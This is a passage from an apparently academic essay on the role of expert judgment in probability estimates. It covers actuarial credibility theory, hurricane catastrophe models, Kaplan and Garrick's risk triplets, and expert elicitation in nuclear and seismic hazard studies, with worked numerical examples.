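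Actuaries could use the formula without deciding which it was. Adding a constant c to the force of mortality multiplies the chance of surviving t years by e⁻ᶜᵗ, which affects an annuity's value in the same way as a higher interest rate. Two actuaries studying deaths in Barbados found that they could value annuities there at 4 per cent interest by looking up the standard values at 4½ per cent for people three years older. In other work, the formula's smoothness was a drawback because it erased real irregularities along with accidental ones. For example, the formula did not suit people in their first years of insurance, whose mortality follows a different course because insurers have only recently selected them.

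### Credibility theory

A life insurer sees each customer die only once. An insurer that covers employers for injuries to their workers may see many accidents at the same firm, and has to decide how far to trust that firm's own record. Whitney (1918), in *The Theory of Experience Rating*, gives the example of a machine shop. With no other information, it should pay the average rate for machine shops. If it is large, its own accidents may be a better guide. Credibility theory combines the two:

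estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × class rate.

The weight Z, called the credibility, lies between 0 and 1. In the version named after the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann,

Z = n / (n + k),

where n is the number of years on record. The constant k is the variance of a firm's yearly results around its own long-run rate, divided by the variance of long-run rates among firms in the class. So the firm's own record counts for more when it is long, when its results are steady and when the class is mixed.

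Suppose a haulier with ten lorries has had 4 accidents in four years, a rate of 0.10 per lorry per year. The rate for all hauliers is 0.05, and k is 16. Then Z = 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06. If accidents occur independently, a k of 16 means hauliers' long-run rates have a standard deviation of about 0.018. If the standard deviation were twice as large, k would be 4, Z would be 0.5 and the estimate would be 0.075.

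Early credibility formulas took this spread largely from judgment. Whitney thought that measuring it for every class of firm was obviously impossible in practice. His formula used a firm's expected losses, E, instead of years, so that Z = E / (E + K), and he wrote that "in practice K must be determined by judgment". *The Practice of Experience Rating* (Michelbacher, 1918) describes how a committee did this. The members first chose a more complicated formula whose results agreed with good actuarial and underwriting judgment, and tried it on 190 Illinois employers. They then replaced it with Whitney's simple formula, choosing constants that gave similar results. K was 18,000 for deaths and permanent total disabilities and 8,000 for other losses. An employer with expected losses of $2,000 in each group would have a credibility of 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

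The figure of 18,000 came from experienced people's views of what a fair set of rates would look like, not from measurement. Michelbacher still believed, with some justification, that the theory had narrowed the use of judgment. Underwriters had previously argued over the largest discount to allow and how bad a record had to be before it affected the price. Under the theory, they had to agree on only a few constants, and anyone could calculate the effect of changing one.

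Thirty years later, Bailey (1950), in *Credibility Procedures*, admitted that actuaries still chose all these values by judgment and that their only proof of the method was that it worked. He also gave the method a firmer basis by showing that, for certain starting distributions, credibility formulas follow exactly from Bayes' theorem. One such formula is the rule (a + s) / (a + b + n) for Beta distributions, where k equals a + b. Jewell, in *The Credible Distribution*, credits Bühlmann with showing in 1967 that, in general, the formulas are the best linear approximation to the Bayesian answer.

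Bailey was defending actuaries against statisticians who wanted estimates to rest on new data alone. He pointed out that the most likely result for many policies is no loss, so an actuary who priced each policy on its most likely result would collect no premium on those policies to pay claims.

Richard von Mises supported the use of Bayes' theorem but rejected a subjective reading of it. In *Discussion of Papers Read at the May 22, 1950 Meeting*, von Mises (1950) insisted that the starting distribution is a frequency like any other probability, not a strength of expectation. In the same discussion, the mathematician John Freund argued that a firm's true rate is a constant, so we can assign probabilities to its possible values only by placing the firm in a class of similar firms. By contrast, Bühlmann (1966), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, recommended "informed underwriting judgment"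 where nobody can work out the distribution from the insurer's own customers. He said that insurers had never managed without subjective judgments, for instance about mortality in old age.

They disagreed about what the starting distribution means, but much less about where its numbers could come from. When the distribution is not known exactly, von Mises too would use reasonable estimates and then check how much they affected the answer. All of them could use 0.05 and 16 for the haulier and arrive at 0.06.

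### Hurricane Andrew and catastrophe models

Credibility theory needs a class with a reliable rate, which American insurers did not have for hurricanes. Karen Clark, who founded the modelling firm AIR, described the problem in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (1986), six years before it became a crisis. She contrasted the $1.6 billion that insurers had paid for catastrophes in 1984 with estimates that a single year could cost more than $16 billion.

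Past claims were a poor guide to hurricane losses because the coast had changed. According to Churney and Ma (2012), writing for AIR, population density on the southeast Atlantic coast rose by 75 per cent between 1970 and 1990. Few hurricanes struck in those years, so insurers had little recent experience of what one would cost. Older storms were still evidence about the weather, but their claims covered only the houses standing at the time. Clark told Business Insurance that people had thought the worst case was about $7 billion, and that even users of the first hurricane model did not really believe its estimates of up to $60 billion.

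Kozlowski and Mathewson introduced actuaries to the standard framework for catastrophe models in *Measuring and Managing Catastrophe Risk*. Analysts usually divide this framework into three modules. The hazard module generates thousands of possible storms, each with a yearly frequency, and calculates the wind speed at every insured address. The vulnerability module converts wind speed into the share of a building's value that it destroys. The loss module applies the terms of the policy.

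Suppose that a storm that comes once every 100 years on average destroys 15 per cent of a $200,000 house. The damage is $30,000. If the owner pays the first $4,000, the insurer pays $26,000, so this storm adds $260 a year to the expected cost of the policy. A storm that comes once every 20 years on average and destroys 2 per cent of the house adds nothing, because the owner pays for all the damage. Adding up the yearly amounts for every storm in the model gives the policy's expected yearly cost.

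Hurricane Andrew reached Florida in August 1992. It cost insurers $15.5 billion, and eleven of them became insolvent. AIR had published an estimate within hours. According to Churney and Ma, AIR said losses could reach $13 billion, which would put the actual figure about a fifth above its upper limit. The Catastrophe Modelling Working Party (2006), a group of British actuaries, reports instead that AIR said losses could exceed $13 billion, which would make the estimate correct but vague. Either way, the estimate was much closer than the old worst case of $7 billion, and insurers began to use the models widely.

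That success tested only part of the model. When AIR made its estimate, it already knew where Andrew had landed and roughly how strong it was. The estimate therefore depended on the wind, the buildings and the policies, not on how often such storms occur. Clark (1992) argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that Andrew was not a rare event, but one storm could not show whether she was right. An insurer also needs the frequency of such storms to set a yearly premium, and the first models took it from statistics of past hurricanes.

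In 2006 another modelling firm, RMS, stopped relying on the long-run average. It asked a panel of hurricane scientists to consider several statistical models and used the results to forecast the next five years. Claims Journal (2006) reported that expected yearly losses across the Gulf Coast, Florida and the Southeast were on average 40 per cent higher than with frequencies from 1900 to 2006. A newspaper investigation quoted in *82 Billion Prediction* (Pielke, 2010) found that the change left insurers $82 billion short of the money they now needed. Pielke, who took part in the firm's 2008 panel, called its method biased and its result predetermined.

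No major hurricane made landfall in the United States from 2006 to 2010. The long-run average is about three landfalls every five years, and at that rate the probability of five years without one is about 5 per cent. If the rate had risen by a third, the probability would have been about 2 per cent. The quiet years therefore favoured the old rate by less than three to one, which was hardly a test of the judgment that premiums had depended on in the meantime.

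### Rules on judgment

Regulators and professional bodies let actuaries use judgment. Solvency II is the European Union's regime for insurers' capital. Article 2 of its main implementing regulation, from 2015, requires insurers to base their assumptions on the expertise of people who understand the risks, and calls this expert judgment. Insurers must also tell the people in the firm who use an assumption how reliable it is and what its limits are. Under the article, judgment is the basis of the assumptions in any calculation, including one with plentiful records.

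In the United States, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25, revised in 2013, covers credibility. Under this standard, actuaries should use professional judgment in choosing a procedure, and they may sometimes give a record full, partial or no credibility without a rigorous mathematical model. Standard No. 38, revised in 2021, covers catastrophe models, which use meteorology and engineering that few actuaries have studied. An actuary may rely on experts in those fields but still has to understand the basics of the model and consider whether it suits the purpose.

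These rules match how actuaries have mostly worked. Halley judged that Breslau's population was steady, Whitney's colleagues chose K, and RMS's panel helped decide how many hurricanes to expect. In each case judgment was a step in a calculation that also used records. Knight noticed the same thing about fire insurers.

Sometimes, though, the rate was a judgment estimate. Stellwagen recalls in *Automobile Rate Making* that for many years underwriters set car insurance rates largely by judgment, with few statistics, and that the business grew faster than the statistics did. New classes of car or driver had no records. Actuaries treated such rates as provisional, to be replaced as claims came in. The credibility formula replaces them gradually. With k at 16, a haulier's own record outweighs the class rate after sixteen years, even if the class rate began as a guess. Estimates of hurricane frequency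 improve much more slowly, because a century of records contains only about sixty major landfalls nationwide, and far fewer on any one stretch of coast.

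## Probability of frequency in risk analysis

Engineers who study nuclear accidents face a worse version of the hurricane insurers' problem, because the events they most want to assess have hardly ever happened. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) offered them a vocabulary that risk analysts still use. They kept both of the old meanings of "probability", gave each its own name and combined them in one calculation.

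### Three questions and a list

Kaplan and Garrick start from three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario sᵢ, its likelihood pᵢ and the damage xᵢ. The risk is the whole set:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, ..., N.

They rejected the common definition of risk as probability times consequence. Suppose one scenario kills one person with probability 0.1 and another kills 1,000 people with probability 0.0001. Both products are 0.1 deaths, but few people would regard the dangers as the same. The list preserves the difference by recording each scenario's probability and consequence separately. An analyst can also sort the list by severity and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst scenario, to get a curve showing the probability of damage at or above each level.

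### The lottery basket

Kaplan and Garrick thought that frequentists and subjectivists were both right, but about different things. They reserved "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. To show that risk depends on knowledge, they described a man in Los Angeles who did not know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in was safe, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

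To put numbers on states of knowledge, they imagine you drawing a coupon blindfolded from a well-mixed basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. They define "probability 0.632" as your degree of confidence that its number will be 632 or less. If you then give your horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow, everyone knows how confident you are. The basket serves as a standard of measurement, so measuring your confidence doesn't require repeating the race.

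Kaplan and Garrick argued that when data is scarce "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". They were replying to the common complaint that probability can't be used without enough data, and they reasoned that statistics is the science of handling data and probability is the science of handling the lack of it. Frequentists conclude the opposite. According to an appendix to the National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, their approach requires hard data on the basic events, preferably plenty of it, before analysts can do a probabilistic risk assessment, the engineering practice of listing accident scenarios and calculating their frequencies and consequences. Each conclusion follows from how that side defines probability. Kaplan and Garrick's definition lets someone with little data state a probability, but it doesn't give other people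 a reason to rely on it.

### A belief about a rate

People who see a risk curve tend to ask how confident the analyst is in it, and by Kaplan and Garrick's account this uncertainty was the Lewis Committee's main criticism of the Reactor Safety Study. If the curve already expresses confidence, the question seems to make no sense. They gave it one by imagining that someone carries out the same plan many times and records how often each scenario occurs. Nobody has done this, so the frequency φᵢ is unknown, and the analyst describes it with a distribution of belief:

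R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ)}.

The single risk curve becomes a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. For example, the analyst is 90 per cent confident that damage of a given size or worse happens no more often than the 90 per cent curve shows.

In his lecture to the Society for Risk Analysis, Kaplan called this format "probability of frequency" and thought it much more useful than a plain frequency or a plain probability. If 100 mice receive a dose of poison, the share that fall ill is a frequency, and confidence that one particular mouse will fall ill is a probability. A probability of frequency is the analyst's distribution over the share of a whole, undosed population that would fall ill if dosed. If none of the 100 mice falls ill, that share is almost certainly below one in ten, but the test is too small to distinguish one in 10,000 from one in a million, so the distribution should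 stay wide at the low end.

### The turbine

Kaplan and Garrick's main example is a turbine trip, an unplanned shutdown of a power plant's turbine. Engineers estimating how often it will happen have three kinds of information: general knowledge of the turbine's design and operation, the plant's own record, and the records of similar turbines elsewhere. Kaplan and Garrick put the general knowledge and the other plants' records into the prior distribution, and use the plant's own record as the evidence in Bayes' theorem.

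They give no figures, so suppose that the engineers describe the yearly frequency φ with a Gamma distribution of shape 1 and rate 10 years. Its mean is the shape divided by the rate, or 0.1 trips a year, and it puts 90 per cent of the belief between 0.005 and 0.30. The plant then has 2 trips in 5 years. If trips happen independently and at a steady rate, the probability of k trips in T years is

P(k | φ) = (φT)ᵏ e^(−φT) / k!

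Multiplying this by the prior and rescaling gives another Gamma distribution, in which the trips add to the shape and the years add to the rate. The new mean is

(1 + 2) / (10 + 5) = 0.2 trips a year,

with 90 per cent of the belief between 0.055 and 0.42. The plant's own rate was 0.4, so the estimate has moved a third of the way from 0.1 towards it. Bühlmann's credibility formula gives the same answer with five years on record and k at 10.

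The distribution also gives the probability of at least one trip in the coming year, which is 1 − (15/16)³, or about 0.18. The 0.2 is a rate, and could be more than 1 for a worse turbine. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) argues that the triplets leave this step too vague, because likelihoods become probabilities only when someone scales them to add up to 1.

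The engineers need to use the other plants' records carefully, because some plants presumably trip more than others. Suppose the records show 100 trips in 1,000 years. If every plant had the same trip rate, the engineers could start from a shape of 100 and a rate parameter of 1,000 years, and two trips at their own plant would raise the mean only to 0.101. Kaplan and Garrick mention a two-stage calculation, which first uses the other plants to estimate how much trip rates vary between plants and then uses that spread as the prior for this one. A shape of 1 describes plants whose rates vary a great deal, which is why the two trips counted for so much. The engineers also have to decide which plants are similar enough to include.

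### Scenarios nobody has thought of

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that any list of accidents is finite and leaves some out. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, but pointed out that whatever people build instead of reactors will have unlisted accidents too. That is true, though a familiar technology may have fewer of them. They also added a category called "other" to the list, for all the scenarios nobody has thought of, and proposed to estimate its frequency in the same way as the turbine's. The evidence for this estimate is that no such scenario has occurred at any plant, since otherwise it would be on the list.

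This works less well than it did for the turbine, because the starting distribution determines the answer. Suppose that reactors have run for 500 years in total and no unlisted scenario has severely damaged a core. A prior with a shape of 1 and a rate close to zero then gives a mean frequency of about one event in 500 years. Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, reports that the Reactor Safety Study put severe core damage at about one event in 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years. The "other" category would therefore have at least twenty times the frequency of all the listed scenarios combined. If an engineer instead starts with a rate of 100,000 years, the mean is one in 100,500 years, almost the same as before the 500 years of experience were counted.

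The zero is also guaranteed because analysts add each unforeseen accident to the list once it happens. An industry that had suffered three such accidents in 500 years would still have none in its "other" category. Counting the accidents that were missing from analysts' earlier lists would be more informative, though a longer list today may miss fewer.

### Events that can happen only once

Kaplan and Garrick define the frequency of turbine trips as the average rate over "millions, and millions of years" of operating the plant. No turbine lasts that long, but there are many turbines and they trip fairly often, so the idealisation causes few problems.

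The space shuttle also flew often enough for its estimated frequency of loss to be compared with its record. Apostolakis cites an early risk assessment whose analysts were 90 per cent confident that the rate of loss was between one in 230 flights and one in 76. There were two losses in 113 flights. The chance of at least two is about 44 per cent at the higher rate and 9 per cent at the lower. Older studies had apparently given rates as low as one in 100,000, at which the chance would be less than one in a million. This is a weak test of the analysts' range because they probably knew about the first loss.

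A frequency is harder to define for the slope at Åknes in Norway, where a slide of up to 100 million cubic metres of rock threatens the tourist site of Geiranger, because the same rock can't fall twice. *On probability in risk analysis of natural disasters* uses this case to argue that the frequency interpretation fails when data are limited. We can imagine many copies of the slope, but exact copies in the same weather would presumably all fall in a given year or all stay up. To get a frequency between 0 and 1, something has to differ between the copies. Rainfall could, since it varies from year to year. But the cracks inside the mountain are already there, and if the copies have different cracks only because nobody has mapped the real ones, the "frequency" is a measure of the analyst's uncertainty.

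Aven and Zio (2010) similarly object, in *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment*, that giving a unique situation a frequency often means inventing a population of similar situations. They think it makes no sense to speak of the frequency of a terrorist attack, but they consider an explosion at a process plant a less obvious case.

Analysts can do without the frequency. Aven (2010) shows how for a liquefied natural gas plant near Stavanger, with a simplified event tree. The probability of a gas release is 0.005. The gas ignites at once with probability 0.3, which in this model harms nobody. Otherwise it ignites later with probability 0.2, and then either burns, killing 5 people, or explodes, killing 10, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The probability of ten deaths is therefore

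0.005 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.00042.

Each number is a degree of belief. Aven would introduce a frequency only if the analysts could justify treating the cases as similar, or more formally as exchangeable.

### Whether the evidence leaves room for opinion

Kaplan preferred the term "evidence-based" probability and said that it contained no opinion. Analysts should therefore never ask experts for their opinions. They should ask what the experts have seen, work with the group to list what happened, separate from anyone's interpretation of it, and apply Bayes' theorem to each item. This should remove some disagreements, because people who give different numbers often know different facts.

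Two engineers can still disagree after using the same evidence. Suppose both expect one trip in ten years. One uses a Gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 10 years. The other is more certain and uses shape 10 and rate 100 years. After 2 trips in 5 years, their means are 0.2 and 0.114 trips per year, although both used all the listed evidence and did the arithmetic correctly.

A follower of Jaynes would reply that they can't both have described their background knowledge correctly. Aven and Zio discuss one rule for describing it, maximum entropy. The analyst specifies a few features of the distribution, such as its mean, and the rule gives the distribution that adds the least information beyond them. If all the engineers know is that the mean frequency is 0.1 a year, the result is the Gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 10 years. But they could equally apply the rule to the time between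 trips, with a mean of 10 years. The same two trips in five years then give a mean frequency of about 0.31. Strictly, a mean frequency of 0.1 and a mean gap of 10 years are different assumptions, but an engineer who says "about once in ten years" hasn't chosen between them. Kaplan's procedure is therefore free of opinion only once everyone accepts the same starting distribution.

### Apostolakis and Aven on what probability leaves out

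Flage and colleagues also quote Apostolakis, who argued in 1990 that every probability should be treated as a degree of belief because all uncertainty comes from not knowing whether a proposition is true. On this view, an unknown trip rate is something we can have beliefs about, like the unmeasured thickness of a pipe.

In a 2003 article, Apostolakis answers critics who say that nobody can calculate realistic probabilities for well-defended systems. He takes them to want the number of failures divided by the number of trials, and replies that these systems don't fail often. Analysts have to use all the available evidence, which he says is mainly past experience and expert judgment. He also thinks that nobody should use the results in a decision until independent experts have reviewed them, and in his account that review is largely what entitles others to rely on them.

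Aven agrees that these probabilities are degrees of belief but thinks they describe only part of a risk. He imagines an analyst in the 1970s who gives a 1 per cent probability that a diver on offshore oil projects will have health problems over the next thirty years. Nothing known at the time strongly suggested otherwise, but many divers later became seriously ill. The 1 per cent figure did not reflect how poorly people understood the effects of diving. Aven would therefore report the knowledge and assumptions behind a probability with the number. At the gas plant, the calculated frequency of accidents killing at least 100 people rose 56-fold between the operator's first study and a later one that included the engineering details. *Prediction in a risk analysis context* (2018) also favours treating a risk analysis as an account of the assessor's judgments and uncertainties rather than an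 estimate of a true risk.

When an event has an uncertain frequency, Kaplan and Garrick's second level provides some of what Aven wants. The distribution for the turbine's trip frequency shows how far off the engineers' estimate could be, provided that trips occur independently and at a steady rate. A single probability of a terrorist attack comes with no such distribution.

Aven says that analysts base their probabilities on hard data, expert judgments and models. These sources resemble the typology's three categories of frequency, model and judgment, but Aven treats them all as inputs to a single kind of probability. Kaplan and Garrick use two concepts, frequency and probability, and treat probability as a belief about frequency. The turbine's 0.2 is based on records from the plant and others like it, knowledge of the design, a model of trips as independent events, and someone's choice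 of a starting distribution. It therefore fits all three categories of the typology. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, it is the mean of a probability distribution for one frequency.

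## Expert judgment as evidence in nuclear and seismic studies

Anyone who wants to rely on the 0.2 needs to know who chose the starting distribution for the turbine and why. Early nuclear risk studies often did not record such choices. After reviewers objected, analysts developed written procedures for obtaining probabilities from experts, a practice now called expert elicitation.

### The Reactor Safety Study

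In 1957 an American government study estimated the worst that a reactor accident could do, but not how likely an accident was, because people thought the probability couldn't be calculated. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attempted the calculation in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, which it had inherited from the Atomic Energy Commission. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the project, which took 60 people three years.

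Rasmussen's team put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 a year. They allowed for an error of a factor of 5 in either direction, a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. American plants of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, but this barely tested the estimate. Even if the true rate had been a hundred times higher, the chance of no melt in that time would have been more than one in three.

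The team therefore calculated the figure using fault trees and event trees. The summary for general readers says they used data on component failures, operator errors and maintenance errors, but doesn't mention that engineers had estimated many of the probabilities by judgment.

### What the Lewis group objected to

In 1977 the NRC asked a group of critics, defenders and newcomers, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review Rasmussen's study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) approved of fault trees and event trees but found much wrong with how Rasmussen's team had used them.

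They distinguished three sources for a probability, much as the typology does. For data, they asked whether there were enough and whether they came from similar enough systems. For a theoretical model, they asked whether it was realistic, and for judgment, how much experience the person had. They didn't consider any of the three suspect in itself. The final odds at a racetrack, for example, are judgments, but they match the results well over the long run.

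The racetrack comparison is generous to the engineers, because bettors see the results of thousands of races and no engineer had seen a commercial reactor's core melt. Lewis and colleagues partly answered this objection by pointing out that nobody had given a subjective probability for a core melt as a whole. Engineers had judged the individual steps leading to one, often steps they knew from experience. The group called this use of judgment necessary and appropriate. It was more worried about steps that nobody had experience with, such as the bursting of the steel vessel that holds the core.

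Their harshest criticism concerned a calculation that combined a model with judgment. A boiling-water reactor shuts down by inserting control rods, and the team wanted the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail. One rod fails with probability 1 in 10,000. If the three fail independently, the answer is 1 in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affects all three, it is 1 in a million. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took the square root of their product:

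√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or 1 in a billion.

An ordinary average of the same two bounds is about 1 in 2 million, or 500 times as high. The evidence didn't favour either average, and the lower bound was absurd because it assumed that the rods had no common weakness. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". They preferred to report bounds where the evidence couldn't support a single number.

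They also described a better way to estimate how often the whole shutdown system would fail. Staff at a German reactor of American design had found the system inoperable during a test, which was one failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. If such a fault lasts two weeks on average before a monthly test reveals it, the system is out of action about 0.006 per cent of the time. One failure is little evidence, but readers can see exactly what this estimate is based on. It is four or five times the probability in the Reactor Safety Study.

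The predicted number of deaths depended partly on a medical judgment about what dose of radiation would kill half the people exposed to it within 60 days. The team used 510 rads for patients who received careful treatment, but the data were weak. Specialists gave Lewis and colleagues values from 400 to 600 rads. The low value would about double the number of deaths, and the high one would halve it.

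Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were sure a factor of 5 was too small an allowance for error. They didn't have time to work out a better allowance. They also complained that readers couldn't tell which numbers were subjective, which were experimental and which came from models.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply from the industry's side, concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. It agreed with the Lewis report about the error bars but not about the average. The NRC then announced, in a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International, that it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. In March 1979, six months after the Lewis report, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly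 melted.

### The revised procedure of NUREG-1150

In February 1987 the NRC published a draft of NUREG-1150, a new study of five plants. It too drew criticism, including from a committee under Herbert Kouts, a former member of the Lewis group. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, describes the new process for gathering judgments as a response to both reviews. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, write that earlier critics had found too little diversity in the choice of experts, outdated methods of asking for probabilities, unclear documentation, and results that did not preserve the uncertainty.

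Other studies had the same problem. *Methods for the elicitation and use of expert opinion in risk assessment*, a review by Garrick's consulting firm Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, covered five areas of practice, from component failure rates to earthquakes. It found that most analysts had used their own common sense to decide how to obtain opinions, rather than relying on people trained to do it.

The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks*, the final version of December 1990, describes the revised procedure in detail:

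1. The analysts chose quantities that were very uncertain, mattered a great deal to the overall risk and had no widely accepted data. The panels could add or drop some. The final list has 28 issues, such as how often the seals of a coolant pump fail.
2. The NRC set up seven panels, each with 3 to 10 experts from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors.
3. Specialists in decision analysis taught the experts to express beliefs as probabilities and warned them about overconfidence. The experts practised on almanac questions, whose answers anyone could look up.
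4. Researchers and plant staff presented the evidence, often over several days, and analysts suggested ways of breaking each issue into smaller questions.
5. The experts had one to four months to study the issues, run calculations and look for more evidence.
6. They met again to explain their methods to each other, but did not discuss their actual numbers, in case some people changed theirs to fit in.
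7. Two analysts, one trained in elicitation and one who knew the subject, usually interviewed each expert alone and recorded the reasons as well as the numbers.
8. The analysts averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights, and each expert checked the record of their own answers.

Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, say that a question should pass a "clairvoyance" test, meaning that someone who could see the future should be able to answer it without asking what it means. Otherwise, two experts may give different numbers because they have understood the question differently. Experts with a financial interest pose another difficulty, since they may also know the most. In NUREG-1150, a pump manufacturer's employee told a panel how the pump behaved under severe stress but did not serve on the panel,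 so its members could decide how far to believe the information.

The panels provided distributions only for the more important issues, and project staff or specialists at national laboratories provided the rest. The analysts then drew about 200 sets of values from all the distributions and calculated the risk for each set. The NRC acknowledged that the resulting risk distributions were subjective because many of the inputs were.

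The procedure addressed the complaint about labels by letting readers find out which numbers came from experts, who was on the panel and what reasons they gave. It was also designed to avoid known errors of judgment, but nobody had checked these experts' answers against measurements in their own field. Practice on almanac questions doesn't replace that check, because someone may know how uncertain they are about the length of a river and still be overconfident about melting fuel.

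### Two estimates of the same earthquakes

Two large studies of earthquake risk showed that the way experts were asked for their judgments could greatly affect the results. After the US Geological Survey reconsidered whether an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 could happen elsewhere in the East, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) each studied nuclear sites east of the Rocky Mountains. They estimated each site's hazard, the yearly probability that ground shaking will exceed a given level.

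A National Research Council panel later reported that the studies ranked the sites in much the same order, but that Livermore's average hazards were consistently higher. The gap varied from site to site, and the panel described the differences as "orders of magnitude".

Part of the gap came from averaging. Suppose four experts put the yearly probability of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 4,800, some 21 times the figure the four gave, and the fifth expert accounts for 96 per cent of it. Livermore's experts disagreed more than EPRI's, so high answers raised its averages more. But averaging doesn't explain why competent people with much the same data had given such different answers.

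In 1987 Livermore's researchers traced the gap to three technical choices. The studies set different minimum earthquake sizes and used different models of how shaking spreads, and only Livermore had corrected for local ground conditions. This also left open why the experts' inputs differed. Further work at Livermore found that they differed because the two teams had elicited them differently. Once the researchers took this into account, the studies' results differed only by small factors, which the panel considered satisfactory given the other uncertainties.

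This result is a problem for the view that elicitation records what experts already believe. A power company could have faced very different conclusions about the same site depending on which team asked the questions.

### Representing the informed community

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI had set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to reconcile the two studies. Once the cause of their disagreement was found, the sponsors instead asked the committee for a procedure that different organisations could apply with comparable results. The committee's guidance appeared in 1997, and its members summarised it in a journal article, *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998). Robert Budnitz had served in the Lewis group, and George Apostolakis is the engineer who held that every probability is a degree of belief.

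*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997) describes four levels of study. The simplest is a review of the literature. At the highest level, a small team called the technical facilitator and integrator brings experts together for a series of workshops, interviews them individually and takes responsibility for the combined result. The experts are meant to question each other's models and evidence at length, whereas those in NUREG-1150 avoided discussing their numbers. Each expert mainly evaluates all the competing models, and defends one only to explain it to the others.

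The goal at every level is to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of views in the informed technical community. To explain this goal, Budnitz and colleagues distinguished four kinds of consensus. Experts might all accept the same value for a quantity, or the same probability distribution for it. They might agree only that a particular distribution represents the views of their panel, or that it represents those of the scientific community as a whole. The guidance calls for the last kind, because people who disagree about earthquakes can often still agree on how to represent the range of views.

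This aim affects how much weight an unusual opinion gets. In an earlier study, one expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale would occur throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five with equal weights, this expert alone would raise the combined probability to at least 0.2. But if everyone on the panel, including the outlier, agrees that only one seismologist in a hundred holds this view, the team could give it a weight of 0.01, reducing its contribution to 0.01. The committee counted someone as an outlier only if the other experts also found no solid data or reasoning behind the view.

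The National Research Council panel liked the workshops and the separation of roles, but in its conclusions it doubted that experts can assess what the whole informed community thinks. This seems to me the most serious objection. Nobody asks the other 95 seismologists, so the weight of 1 in 100 is itself a judgment estimate of other people's judgments.

The panel also thought that the statistics were sometimes more sophisticated than the data justified, and that the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty was sometimes unclear. It suggested that combining opinions by judgment might be at least as valid as using the committee's formulas. It considered the full procedure too expensive for all but critical facilities.

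If two teams now studied the same site and got similar hazard estimates, that would be an improvement on the 1980s, because the result would depend less on which team consulted the experts. Agreement wouldn't show that the estimates were correct, because both teams would have consulted the same expert community, which could be wrong.

### Scoring the experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that tests experts before combining their answers. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, describe the SSHAC approach as a census of opinion. They wanted a procedure that experts and sponsors could accept as scientific before knowing its result, and they thought it had to include some check against observations.

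The check uses seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the analysts know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance, respectively, of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers.

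If sᵢ is the share of answers that actually fall in interval i, pᵢ is the share that should, and N is the number of questions, the method calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

This measure is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated ranges were accurate would do at least this badly by chance. The information score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off.

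Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions. The true answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 in A's four intervals, a perfect match. They fall 3, 7, 7 and 3 in B's, and 5, 5, 5 and 5 in C's, so half of them lie outside C's ranges. The calibration scores are 1 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.00014 for C. If the information scores are 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 3 for C, whose ranges are narrow, then A gets about 86 per cent of the weight, B gets 14 per cent and C gets almost none. With equal weights, C would have a third of the influence.

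An expert can't get a higher weight by giving narrow ranges just to look well informed, because poor calibration lowers the weight much more than added information raises it. With enough questions, experts can expect the highest weight if they state their real beliefs.

By 2008 Cooke and Goossens had results from 45 panels, with 521 experts and 67,001 probability distributions, on subjects from nuclear accidents to volcanoes and dams. Later collections have repeatedly shown that most individual experts score poorly on calibration, usually because their ranges are too narrow. This is a good reason not to rely on one expert's stated certainty, but it doesn't show that weighting experts by their scores is better than taking a simple average.

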